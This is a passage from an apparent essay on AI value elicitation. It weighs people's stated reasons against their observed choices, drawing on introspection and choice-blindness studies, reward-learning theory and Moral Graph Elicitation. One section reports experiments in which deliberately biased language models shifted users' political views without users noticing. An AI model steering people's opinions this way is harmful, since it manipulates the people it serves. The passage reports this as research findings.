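The 2023 result doesn't clearly support either side. A defender of choices might say that people enjoy political fights and are embarrassed to admit it. Someone else might say that people linger over insults the way drivers slow down beside a car crash. However, following an account is also a choice, and usually a more deliberate one than lingering over a post. Users preferred the political tweets they saw when they were just shown the accounts they had chosen to follow. The two kinds of behavior therefore conflict in the audit, and a rule to trust behavior doesn't settle which kind the company should trust. They are also hard to separate, because the algorithm may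 have influenced whom people followed.

The researchers also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common in both feeds. Following people's stated wishes might therefore give them a more agreeable feed and a narrower view of politics. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

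The users answered yes, no or indifferent and gave no reasons, so these were thin preferences too, given with a little more thought. The stated preferences in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, were themselves choices. Participants scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided a budget of coins among types of content to show what they preferred. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Such results are good evidence against treating every click as a considered wish, but they don't show that a person's reasons would be more reliable.

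### Three explanations of one act

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a developer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not infer from that alone what the person wants.

They describe a person in three parts. The policy, π, is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The reward function, R, gives every action a number according to how well it serves the person's goals. The planner, p, is whatever turns those goals into behavior, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if

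p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. With that planner, every possible reward function fits the behavior.

More substantive explanations have the same problem as that planner, which seems like a cheat. For example, the table lists three ways to interpret the behavior of the parent who accepts every invitation to a seven o'clock meeting.

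| Reading | Value of accepting | Value of declining | How the parent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the meetings and is competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Wants to be at home and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Has no goal, only a habit | 0 | 0 | Accepts, whatever the values are |

The parent accepts in all three cases. Watching for longer won't show which reading is right, because each can be extended to cover everything the parent ever does. In the first, we assign a value of 1 to every action the parent takes and 0 to every alternative. In the second, we assign −1 to every action the parent takes and 0 to every alternative, and assume that the parent always picks the worst option.

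All three readings lead to the same forecast for next week's meeting. But an assistant that answers invitations should accept under the first reading and decline under the second, and it could do either under the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the second reading, even though most people would reject it as absurdly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. The three readings need little more than that, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behavior into any of them. A realistic account needs a lot more. It might include that the parent wants to be at home but gives in when a colleague asks in person, and does so more often when tired. Simplicity therefore tends to favor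 the unrealistic readings. It also can't distinguish the realistic account from one in which the parent has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way.

Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem itself. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are more complex.

The theorem applies to reward models too, and there the mirror image is easy to write down. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the higher-scoring answer is more likely to win. With d as the first answer's lead over the second, a developer could assume the reverse, that annotators lean towards the worse answer:

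P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^d)

If we now change the sign of every score, *d* becomes −*d* and the formula gives the same probabilities as the original, so no set of labels could show which version is right. Developers use the original because they assume that people mostly pick what they think is better. That is surely right, but they didn't learn it from the labels. The formula also treats people's errors as random, so if annotators regularly favour an answer for its position or wording, the model will count this as something they value.

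One objection is that people work out one another's goals all the time. If a man slips on ice, nobody concludes that he wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from behavior.

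The theorem also applies when we ask people for reasons. When the parent says "I would rather be at home", that is one more piece of behavior, and it could come from a parent who wants to be at home or from one who wants to sound like a good parent. The statement helps only if we assume that what people say about their goals is usually roughly true. That assumption is natural, and research on confabulation gives some idea of where it fails. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But a developer who refuses to ask still has to decide, without the parent's help, which of the parent's choices were mistakes.

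### Which is better for what

The answer to premise 5 differs across the four senses of reliability.

| Sense | Stated reasons | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| True to the cause | Good for features in plain view, poor for outside influences | Uninformative one at a time, good in large and varied sets |
| Stable over time | Fairly good for broad self-descriptions, untested for values cards | Good for habits and easy cases, poor for close calls |
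| Predictive of conduct | Modest | Good for the same act again, poor from a laboratory task to daily life |
| Endorsed on reflection | Good if the person knows what influenced them | Poor, with some exceptions |

Choices are most clearly better than reasons for finding what caused a decision, provided that somebody designed the options, as Morris and colleagues did with the homes. Ordinary preference labels are less useful for this because two chatbot answers usually differ in length, tone, content and accuracy at once.

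The stability of people's answers depends more on the kind of choice they face than on whether they answer by choosing or by speaking. A developer who wants stable answers could ask about broad priorities or look at long-standing habits. A single verdict on a hard case is likely to be less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues' greeting example shows that answers to trivial cases can also be unstable, because people have no reason to answer them the same way twice.

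Whether someone smoked today is a better predictor of whether they will smoke tomorrow than what they think of smoking. Premise 5 is most convincing in cases like this, and becomes less convincing the more the new situation differs from the old ones. If Ruth has never had an employee, her record with friends and family may not show how she would treat one, but her statement that people should hear the truth while they can still use it at least applies to the case.

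Choices are least reliable as evidence of what people endorse, because people can act for years in ways they would disown. The exceptions are choices about one's own future choices. When a gambler asks a casino to bar her from entering, she makes a sacrifice that is hard to fake, and her request is better evidence of what she endorses than her evenings at the roulette table. But if she made one such request and gambled on two hundred evenings, a developer who counts acts will conclude that she wants to gamble. Giving the request more weight leads to the conclusion that she wants to stop, but it requires an assumption about her that her behavior alone can't supply.

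## What the interview does to the answer

Asking the gambler is the obvious way to find out whether she wants to stop, provided the conversation doesn't distort her answer. According to Premise 3, neither an interview nor a person's approval of the finished card exposes a sincere mistake. A good interview might expose one by helping people remember the criteria they used when they chose, but it might also give them criteria they didn't have before. Experimental evidence supports both possibilities, and much seems to depend on what the interviewer asks.

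### Jam, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The 49 students tasted five jams, and about half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The others wrote about why they had chosen their major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 among those who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 among those who had.

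The psychologists think people often can't say what makes them like a jam, so they write down features that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as how chunky it is, and then adopt whatever opinion those features suggest. The students in the detergent experiment gave a doubtful reason for an answer they had already chosen, but the jam tasters seem to have changed their answers to fit their reasons. Their ratings closely matched what they had written, so only comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

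Newell and Shanks question the design. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes and written about whatever was easy to describe. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check. And a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

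In a second experiment, 243 students considered which psychology courses to take, and the experts were students who had already taken them. Some wrote down their reasons, while others rated how much each piece of information about each course mattered to them. Both groups' choices were further from the experts' advice than a control group's. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a reader's summary of the research, the effect was weaker for those who wrote reasons, and their ratings of the courses didn't differ significantly from the control group's. Rating every detail made the courses seem more alike. A chatbot that helps someone list everything that might matter could have the same effect.

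In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had participants judge their own choices a few weeks later, which is a better test than asking experts. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman picked one to take home while nobody was watching.

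Of the 21 women in the control group, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh. Only 14 of the 22 women who had given reasons did. These women had found it easy to praise the humorous posters, giving an average of about two reasons for liking each and one for disliking it. Their reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced.

An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, where zero is the average, the control group scored 0.26 and the women who had given reasons scored −0.26. Wilson and his colleagues suggest that the reasons faded from memory and the women went back to their usual way of looking at pictures, which didn't lead them to prefer the cat poster.

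That explanation doesn't cover everything. If the trouble was that reasons had led some women to the wrong poster, those who gave reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as the women in the control group who chose one. But they scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the control women. The groups are small and were formed by the women's own choices, so the gap may mean little. It could also mean that analysing a picture makes people enjoy it less, whichever one they choose. The evidence for lasting regret is therefore weaker than the evidence that giving reasons changes what people pick. Wilson also took part in all three experiments, so they are not independent replications.

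Even so, the results are a problem for thick elicitation, because an interviewer who asks for reasons may get an accurate account of an opinion that formed during the interview and won't last a month.

How much this matters probably depends on the subject. Wilson and colleagues note that people are unlikely to mislead themselves about a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and most of them are the real ones. The effect on satisfaction was also concentrated among women who had taken fewer art courses, although the difference between the more and less experienced women was not statistically significant. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a parent who has argued about homework for years may be unlikely to talk themselves into a new view. Someone who picks the question about the rioters' weapons without having thought about it before may be more likely to, like the students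 who chose posters.

A longer interview may not help either. The researchers mention another study in which people analysed their reasons four times, and their attitudes changed about as much as after one analysis. But the researchers report that people who focus on a feeling without trying to explain it don't show this kind of change.

### Asking how instead of why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund card trick with a different kind of interview. Thirty management or engineering students each chose between two faces 15 times. The researchers planned to switch three of the choices that each student had to explain. For two of these, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked the usual question, why the student had chosen it. For the third, the experimenter left the photograph face down and conducted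 a guided interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview.

The guided interview is about how the person made one particular choice. The interviewer first asks them to return to the moment when they saw the two faces, to hear the question again and to see the photographs as they saw them then. Once they seem to be back in that moment, the interviewer asks what happened when they saw the pictures, and what happened next. If they say they started with the eyes, the interviewer asks whether they saw only the eyes or the whole face. The interviewer also asks how they knew they had decided.

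The interviewer never asks why, because people tend to answer that question with a justification. The interviewer is also supposed to avoid suggesting content. When the person starts to explain or generalise, the interviewer brings them back to the one choice they just made.

In one transcript, a student called Rodolphe said he had looked at the first face and told himself that the other would need something special to compete with her. The interviewer asked how this had happened and whether he had said it in his head. After some hesitation and a 12-second silence, he said he hadn't told himself anything and it was "pure emotions". If the interviewer had instead asked why he liked her, the invented remark might have stayed in his account. Rodolphe may also have taken the repeated question as a hint that his first answer wasn't good enough.

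The two kinds of interview had very different results.

| | After the guided interview | After being asked why |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 25 | 48 |
| Student objected on seeing the wrong face | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Student identified the switch only at the end | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
| Never detected | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

The guided interview raised detection from 33% to 80%. The paper's summary gives a larger contrast by citing the 2005 experiment at Lund, where the detection rate was about 20% after correcting for people who had become suspicious. The 33% is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same students and procedure.

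Most of the 80% who reported the swap did so only at the end, when the experimenter asked whether anything had seemed odd and then explained the trick. When the students first turned the photograph over, only 8 of 25 (32%) objected, even though they had just spent at least 15 minutes recalling the choice. Some of the others had probably noticed and kept quiet. But nobody tells participants in a values interview that their card might be deliberately wrong, so the 32% is the better guide to how often they would speak up. It is still three times the rate after an ordinary "why" question.

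These results call for caution because the study was small, and the interviewer had also switched the photographs and knew which ones were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that using two people would have changed the trick, and they checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. But a transcript won't show whether an interviewer sounded more encouraging, or kept going until a student's memory seemed good enough to catch the switch.

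A bigger problem is that the interview repeatedly made students think about the photographs. They had to say what they remembered best, where they saw the faces in their mind and how large the faces seemed. The researchers attribute the higher detection rate to this repeated recall. They conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose must also rest on reliable memories. This doesn't follow, because a woman may remember exactly what a salesman looked like without knowing why she trusted him. To separate memory of the faces from knowledge of the reasons, the researchers could have added an interview of the same length that asked students to recall the faces but never mentioned the choice.

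They do suggest one direct check, comparing people's accounts of where they looked with recordings of their eye movements. If Rodolphe says he started with the hair and worked down to the jaw, an eye tracker could show whether he did.

All the undetected switches followed choices that people had made by feeling, for example by imagining whether they could talk to the woman. People who had compared features, or combined the two approaches, were much better at detecting the switch. Three of the accounts that didn't lead to detection were especially detailed and coherent, which Petitmengin and colleagues regard as a sign that they were authentic. If they were, even a detailed and authentic account wasn't enough for someone to recognise the wrong face. People in a values interview will also describe many choices that they made by feeling.

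The skill also seems hard to learn. Students who had been through a guided interview were no better at catching later switches when the experimenter simply asked them why they had made their choice, so an interviewer would have to guide them every time.

### What the chatbot asks for

These experiments suggest that asking people to describe one occasion is safer than asking them to justify themselves. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation has four strategies, only one of which asks for a remembered episode. The last column of the table suggests how each strategy might stay closer to something the participant can remember.

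| Strategy | What the answer is likely to be | A closer question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | A theory about what one usually attends to | When did you last face a choice like this, and what did you notice first? |
| Underlying good | A justification of the rule | When was this rule last hard to follow, and what happened? |
| The participant's history | A memory, selected because it fits the value | When was this value last at stake, whichever way you acted? |
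| Role models | A theory about somebody else | What have you seen this person do? |

The question about history is the most promising, but the chatbot asks for a time when the participant lived by the value. If the value is patience, almost everyone can think of one occasion when they were patient. Asking about the last time their patience was tested would reveal more.

Questions that invite a justification are sometimes appropriate. If a card is supposed to be a commitment, the developer needs to know what the participant thinks is worth protecting, and asking what a rule is good for is a sensible way to find out. But the developer shouldn't put the answer on the card as something the participant attends to when choosing.

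In the published interview about abortion, the chatbot asked early on for a personal story, and the participant eventually told one about the pregnancy scare in college. The chatbot replied that they had been "torn" between their situation and their faith, although they had said only that they were more concerned with themselves. It then asked what stood out when they looked back. That question was about how they see the episode now, and they answered by describing how they had matured. A guided interviewer would have stayed with the scare itself and asked where they were and what came to mind first.

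The participant also repeated the chatbot's wording. When the chatbot asked whether the things they attended to "open up new possibilities", the participant replied that these things would open up new possibilities if they remembered to look to the Bible. When it asked whether consulting the Bible made them more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values, the participant said yes to both in nearly the same words. A developer who reads only the participant's answers might think the participant came up with these phrases.

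A chatbot could avoid much of this by asking shorter questions and letting people finish describing what happened before telling them what they seem to value. It could also look for some of the signs guided interviewers use to tell remembering from theorising. People who are remembering tend to say "I", mention particular places and times, and use concrete words. When the participant said that "the Bible will tell us how for just about any circumstance", they had moved from one memory to a general belief, and a guided interviewer would have brought them back to the memory.

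Guided interviewers also watch for other signs that can't be seen or heard in a text chat, such as people looking away into empty space, speaking more slowly and moving their hands. They also have much more time. In the experiment, they spent at least 17 minutes on a choice that participants had only just made, typically in about three seconds. Most participants in Moral Graph Elicitation finished the whole process, including voting, in less than 17 minutes, and they might have been describing something from years ago.

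### When the model writes the words

The chatbot also drafts the card, so the participant approves wording they didn't write. There is evidence that text from a language model can change what people say they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. This group's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

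Later experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci found similar shifts on other political issues. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about the bias didn't prevent the shift. Conversations with a chatbot can also shift people's views. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) let people talk freely with a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or had no deliberate slant. People tended to move towards their chatbot's slant, even if they supported the other party.

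The researchers in these experiments biased the models on purpose, whereas the developers of a values chatbot would try to avoid bias. We can't use the results to estimate how much an ordinary interview influences people, but they do make it harder to assume that participants will notice a slant and resist it. A values chatbot does have one kind of slant, because its job is to turn whatever people say into a list of things that sound worth cherishing. For example, someone whose real criterion was to avoid an argument may end up with a card about harmony.

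Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the stories that participants read before voting on which values are wiser. They had GPT-4 write each story so that moving from one value to the other would look like a gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to have the model also write each story in the opposite direction and show that version to other participants. If a majority of each group agreed that the person had become wiser, their votes would mostly reflect how persuasive the stories were.

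People's approval of their own cards has a similar weakness, because people readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which each student thought was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A values card is more specific than Forer's sketch, but items such as "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions" would suit many people.

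The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation came close to testing this by accident. Nearly everyone who saw a merged card approved it, but the system merged only cards it had classified as equivalent, so nobody knows how many people would have approved a card that didn't match.

### A test with the wrong card

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make. What follows is a proposal, since the 2024 trial did not include such a test.

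After a normal interview, the researchers would assign each participant at random to see one of four cards as if it were their own:

- the card that the model wrote from their interview
- the same card with one item replaced by something they never mentioned
- a card from another participant who answered the same question but described a different value
- a pleasant, general card that the researchers wrote in advance for everyone in this group

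Each participant would see only one card, because people become suspicious after several switches. The researchers would record whether the participant approved the card, asked for changes or rejected it. They need the first group as a comparison, because some people will reject even an accurate card. A high rejection rate for the wrong cards means little if people reject their own just as often.

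Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of all cards misdescribe the person, and that people approve 95% of the accurate ones. If they also approve 80% of the inaccurate ones, then the share of approved cards that are inaccurate is

(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Approval would have reduced the share of inaccurate cards only from 25% to 22%. If people approved only 20% of the inaccurate cards, the share would fall to about 7%, and approval would be a useful check. The published trial reports how often people approve their cards, but we would also need to know how often they approve inaccurate ones to calculate the reduction.

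With 500 participants, as in the original trial, each group would have 125. An approval rate near 50% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 20%.

The second part would come a week later. Without mentioning the switch, the researchers would show participants the card they had seen and the card from their interview, side by side and in random order. Participants would mark which items came from their own interview, and separately which they stand by now. (Those who had seen their own card would get someone else's for comparison.)

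If people who approved a wrong card can later pick out their own, they probably noticed the problem and kept quiet, or didn't read the card carefully. A developer could address that by showing people the transcript next to the card and asking them to reject at least one item. It would be more serious if people claimed the wrong items as their own, because the card would then have changed what they remember saying. If they knew an item wasn't theirs but stood by it anyway, they might have learned something from the card, and the researchers should ask again after explaining the switch.

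The hardest part would be choosing the substitute cards. Many parents care about both discipline and curiosity, so a mother who approves another parent's card may simply agree with it. The researchers could have independent readers compare each substitute with the participant's transcript, and use only the substitutes that conflict with the transcript. The cards with one altered item would also help, since a participant can agree with an item and still know that they never said it.

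The researchers could also ask half of the participants the chatbot's current questions and the other half questions about one occasion. If the second group caught more of the altered cards, that would be a reason to change the chatbot, but it would raise the same doubt as the students who caught more switched photographs. People can recognise a wrong card because they remember the interview, without knowing any more about their own choices. The manager who thinks she cares about respect would probably reject a card about efficiency at once, even though she is wrong about why she dislikes her employee.

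## Combining stated values with evidence from behavior

The manager's conduct could provide evidence that her interview can't. If she tolerates blunt remarks from everyone except this one employee, her reaction probably isn't about respect. Developers who accept the objection's weaker conclusion, that they should keep thick elicitation but check it, need to compare what people say with what they do in this way. They also have to decide how much weight to give each source and what to do when the two disagree.

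### One belief from two kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, can combine the two sources:

P(values | statement, choices) ∝ P(values) × P(statement | values) × P(choices | values)

The left side is the probability that a person holds certain values, given what they said and what they chose. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(values) is the prior, the probability before any evidence. The other two terms are likelihoods, which give the probability of the statement and of the choices if the person holds those values.

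Suppose a developer wants to know whether Nadia puts honesty or comfort first when she judges a chatbot's replies to upset people. Before asking her, the developer considers both equally likely. Nadia says "honesty". The developer assumes that 80% of people who put honesty first would say this, and that 50% of people who put comfort first would too, because honesty sounds admirable. Her answer raises the probability that she puts honesty first from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

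She then compares ten pairs of replies, one honest and one comforting, and picks the comforting reply seven times. If each choice has a 0.7 chance of fitting a person's leading value, the two hypotheses score as follows (the equal priors cancel out):

Honesty first: 0.8 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.00006

Comfort first: 0.5 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.00111

The probability that Nadia puts honesty first is now 0.00006 / (0.00006 + 0.00111), or about 5%.

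But perhaps Nadia mostly picks whichever reply is longer, and her values only occasionally change her choice. If the developer lowers 0.7 to 0.55 for this reason, the same evidence gives a probability of about 42% that she puts honesty first. The table varies the assumptions about both sources and keeps the evidence fixed. Each entry is the probability that Nadia puts honesty first.

| Chance that a choice fits the leading value | If 80% of comfort-first people would say "honesty" | If 50% would | If 10% would |
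|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.55 | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | 89% |

One word and ten choices can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on how the developer thinks each source errs. An experiment could measure some of these errors. For example, the test with substituted cards would show how readily people accept a value they never expressed.

Lowering 0.7 to 0.55 only works if length affects Nadia's choices at random. If the comforting replies tend to be longer, length consistently pushes her choices in the same direction. With 70 comforting choices out of 100, the formula gives a probability of only about 0.05% that she puts honesty first, even with the cautious figure of 0.55. More choices of this kind would make the developer surer of a conclusion that length had produced. A better approach would be to compare replies of equal length, or to add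 length to the model as a separate influence.

Statements can also be overcounted. If Nadia says "honesty" in ten interviews and the developer counts each as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 99%, though she may only be repeating herself. The formula also requires errors in her statement to be independent of errors in her choices. If she has just told an interviewer that she values honesty, she may pick honest replies to stay consistent, so the developer should probably collect the choices first.

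### Methods that join statements and choices

Transport economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Records of real trips can't show whether people would use a railway line that nobody has built, so researchers also ask people to choose between hypothetical trips. They then fit one model to both sets of choices, assuming that time and money have the same relative importance in each but allowing one set to be noisier.

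Suppose the survey gives weights of −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per dollar, and the real trips give −0.02 and −0.10. Both sets of weights imply that people would pay 20 cents to save a minute. The weights from the real trips are smaller only because choices on those trips are harder to predict. If the ratios of the weights differed, noise alone wouldn't explain the disagreement. Economists call the hypothetical choices in the survey "stated preferences", but they are still thin preferences.

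Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring many more kinds of evidence into one formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. A user who tells a robot to avoid the rug chose that sentence over others, and a user who switches the robot off chose not to let it continue. The probability of each signal depends on how good the robot behavior it stands for would be:

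P(signal) = e^(β × reward of that signal) / sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two answers and a β of 1, the formula is Bradley–Terry. To combine several signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each with its own β. In Nadia's case, lowering 0.7 to 0.55 amounts to cutting β by about three quarters.

To use a stated value in this way, a developer has to know what else the person might have said. If Nadia would never tell an interviewer that she likes to comfort people with half-truths, she chose "honesty" from a short list of respectable answers, and her choice reveals little. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the robot may get them wrong. The developer also has to work out which behavior the words describe. "Avoid the rug" covers every path that misses the rug,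 but the replies that fit an item like "signs of genuine curiosity" are much harder to list.

Later work has added more kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates six, including ratings, demonstrations and descriptions. Since an expert model generates all six, the simulation doesn't test what happens when people misdescribe their own choices. *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020) describes a system that asks a person to rate an option and name the features they liked or disliked. Knowing the features helps the system learn from fewer questions, but if people confabulate them, it could also learn the wrong preferences faster.

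A second source is most useful when it is ambiguous in a different way from the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources leaves fewer possibilities than either does alone if each rules out some that the other leaves open. The paper adds that most kinds of data from one fixed setting seem to be ambiguous in similar ways, and that data from several settings could help. A developer might therefore learn more from watching Nadia advise friends, colleagues and strangers than from giving her another hundred pairs of chatbot replies to compare.

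### When the sources flatly disagree

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof explain in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) why multiplying the likelihoods can fail. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that infers her preference from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that uses her choices will be just as confident about cake. At least one of them is wrong, perhaps because Alice was trying to impress her friends, or because she picks cake in moments of weakness. Every hypothesis about what she wants then fits one of the sources very badly. The formula still favors one hypothesis, but only because it rescales several tiny numbers to add up to 1.

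In another of their examples, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, but has usually picked cheap ones. The prices are unrealistically low, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The right-hand column comes from comparing each flight with its neighbours.

| Flight | Best if an hour of Alice's time is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
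| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

In the example, Alice's statement implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her past choices imply about 11 cents. If the assistant adds the two sets of weights, it values an hour at $1 and books the five-hour flight, which is not the best choice under either set alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat all four flights as possible and ask Alice before booking.

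They also propose a way to act while still uncertain. They imagine an agent that sometimes follows one source and sometimes the other, and look for goals that would explain this mixture of behavior. In expectation, acting on any of these goals is no worse than acting on the worse of the two sources. They tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen. If one source indicates that the person wants only cake and the other indicates only toast, the agent should make dough, which both foods require, and then wait. Agents using their methods were the least likely to let one source override the other, but occasionally did nothing.

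The simulated kitchen has a handful of ingredients and known recipes, while values cards have no such small, well-defined set of possibilities. An assistant can still follow the same general policy of going ahead where a person's words and conduct agree, and asking before it does something it can't undo.

### Finding out what drove the labels

For preference labels, a developer first has to find out what the choices have in common. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this without a predefined list of features. For each dataset, a small neural network learns 32 features that describe how two answers differ, about four of which apply to any given pair. A language model looks at examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes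 an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. In LMArena, where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, people seemed to have rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left, which also suggests that the result doesn't reflect indifference to the environment. A reward model trained on the labels could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

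Some annotators had also written down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 pairs of answers to see whether each explanation matched any of the features that distinguished the two answers. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used features that did not apply to the pair. The researchers found this surprising because people are thought to be bad at explaining their choices.

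The result shows that people tend to mention real differences between the answers, but an explanation can pass the test by matching a feature that didn't influence the choice. Someone who confabulates with both answers on the screen would also tend to mention real differences. Explanations that didn't match may still be true, since four features can't capture everything that matters about two answers. Across the datasets, the features accounted for about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance.

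A better test would compare people's reasons with their own choices, as Morris and colleagues did with renters. Movva and colleagues already have most of what this test needs. They estimated separate weights for individual annotators and found that about 18% preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most preferred lists. A developer could ask each annotator about format beforehand and see whether the answer predicts their weight. The developer could then do the same for accuracy or flattery, as long as the pairs of responses varied enough in those respects.

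*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim. It derives written principles from a set of preferences and has AI annotators evaluate them. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences and detected the dislike of refusals in LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed. Both methods find features of answers that correlate with people's choices. Showing that a feature causes those choices would require changing it while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

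### How people say they would allocate a kidney

Statements can also suggest what kind of model to fit. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues in which people often changed their answers.

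The standard model for such choices is a weighted sum, in which each extra dependent or year of life adds a fixed amount to a patient's score. In their explanations, half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. One counted one dependent the same as two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Two others thought children mattered only if they, or the patient, were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another. In hard cases, some participants decided by a single fact, while others gave each patient points and added them up.

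As they talked, four of the 20 participants also changed their minds about whether something was relevant. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of quality of life. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants thought assigning weights fitted them best, but they could only say which facts mattered more, not by how much. Many also mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The same confusion between a report and a recommendation affects some values cards.

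These interviews show that the standard model poorly matches how people describe their decisions, but they can't show whether it matches how people make them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect unmentioned considerations that influenced participants. Three choices per person are also too few to fit a model.

In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers fitted a two-step model to people's choices (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*). The model first transforms each fact, for example by turning the number of dependents into a yes or no, and then combines the results to pick a patient. People's accounts helped to suggest which transformations to allow, and their choices determine which ones the model uses. In a kidney allocation task, the new models predicted choices at least as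 well as earlier ones.

This division of labour seems sensible because a false explanation does limited damage. If a man says that he treats one dependent and three dependents alike, the developer can show him pairs of patients who differ only in their number of dependents. If he keeps choosing the patient with three, his account is wrong and the developer can remove the threshold from the model. Without the interview, the developer might not have thought to include such pairs. However, good predictions don't prove that people follow the rules they describe, since different rules can lead to the same choices.

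The model also rules out some influences by design. One of its axioms is that the order of the two options must not affect the choice, so the model can't represent the habit of a shopper who favours the stockings on the right. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms partly describe how people should choose. Most people would probably agree that position shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, but excluding position is still a judgment about which influences to respect, and the developer made it before looking at any data.

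### Who should win a conflict

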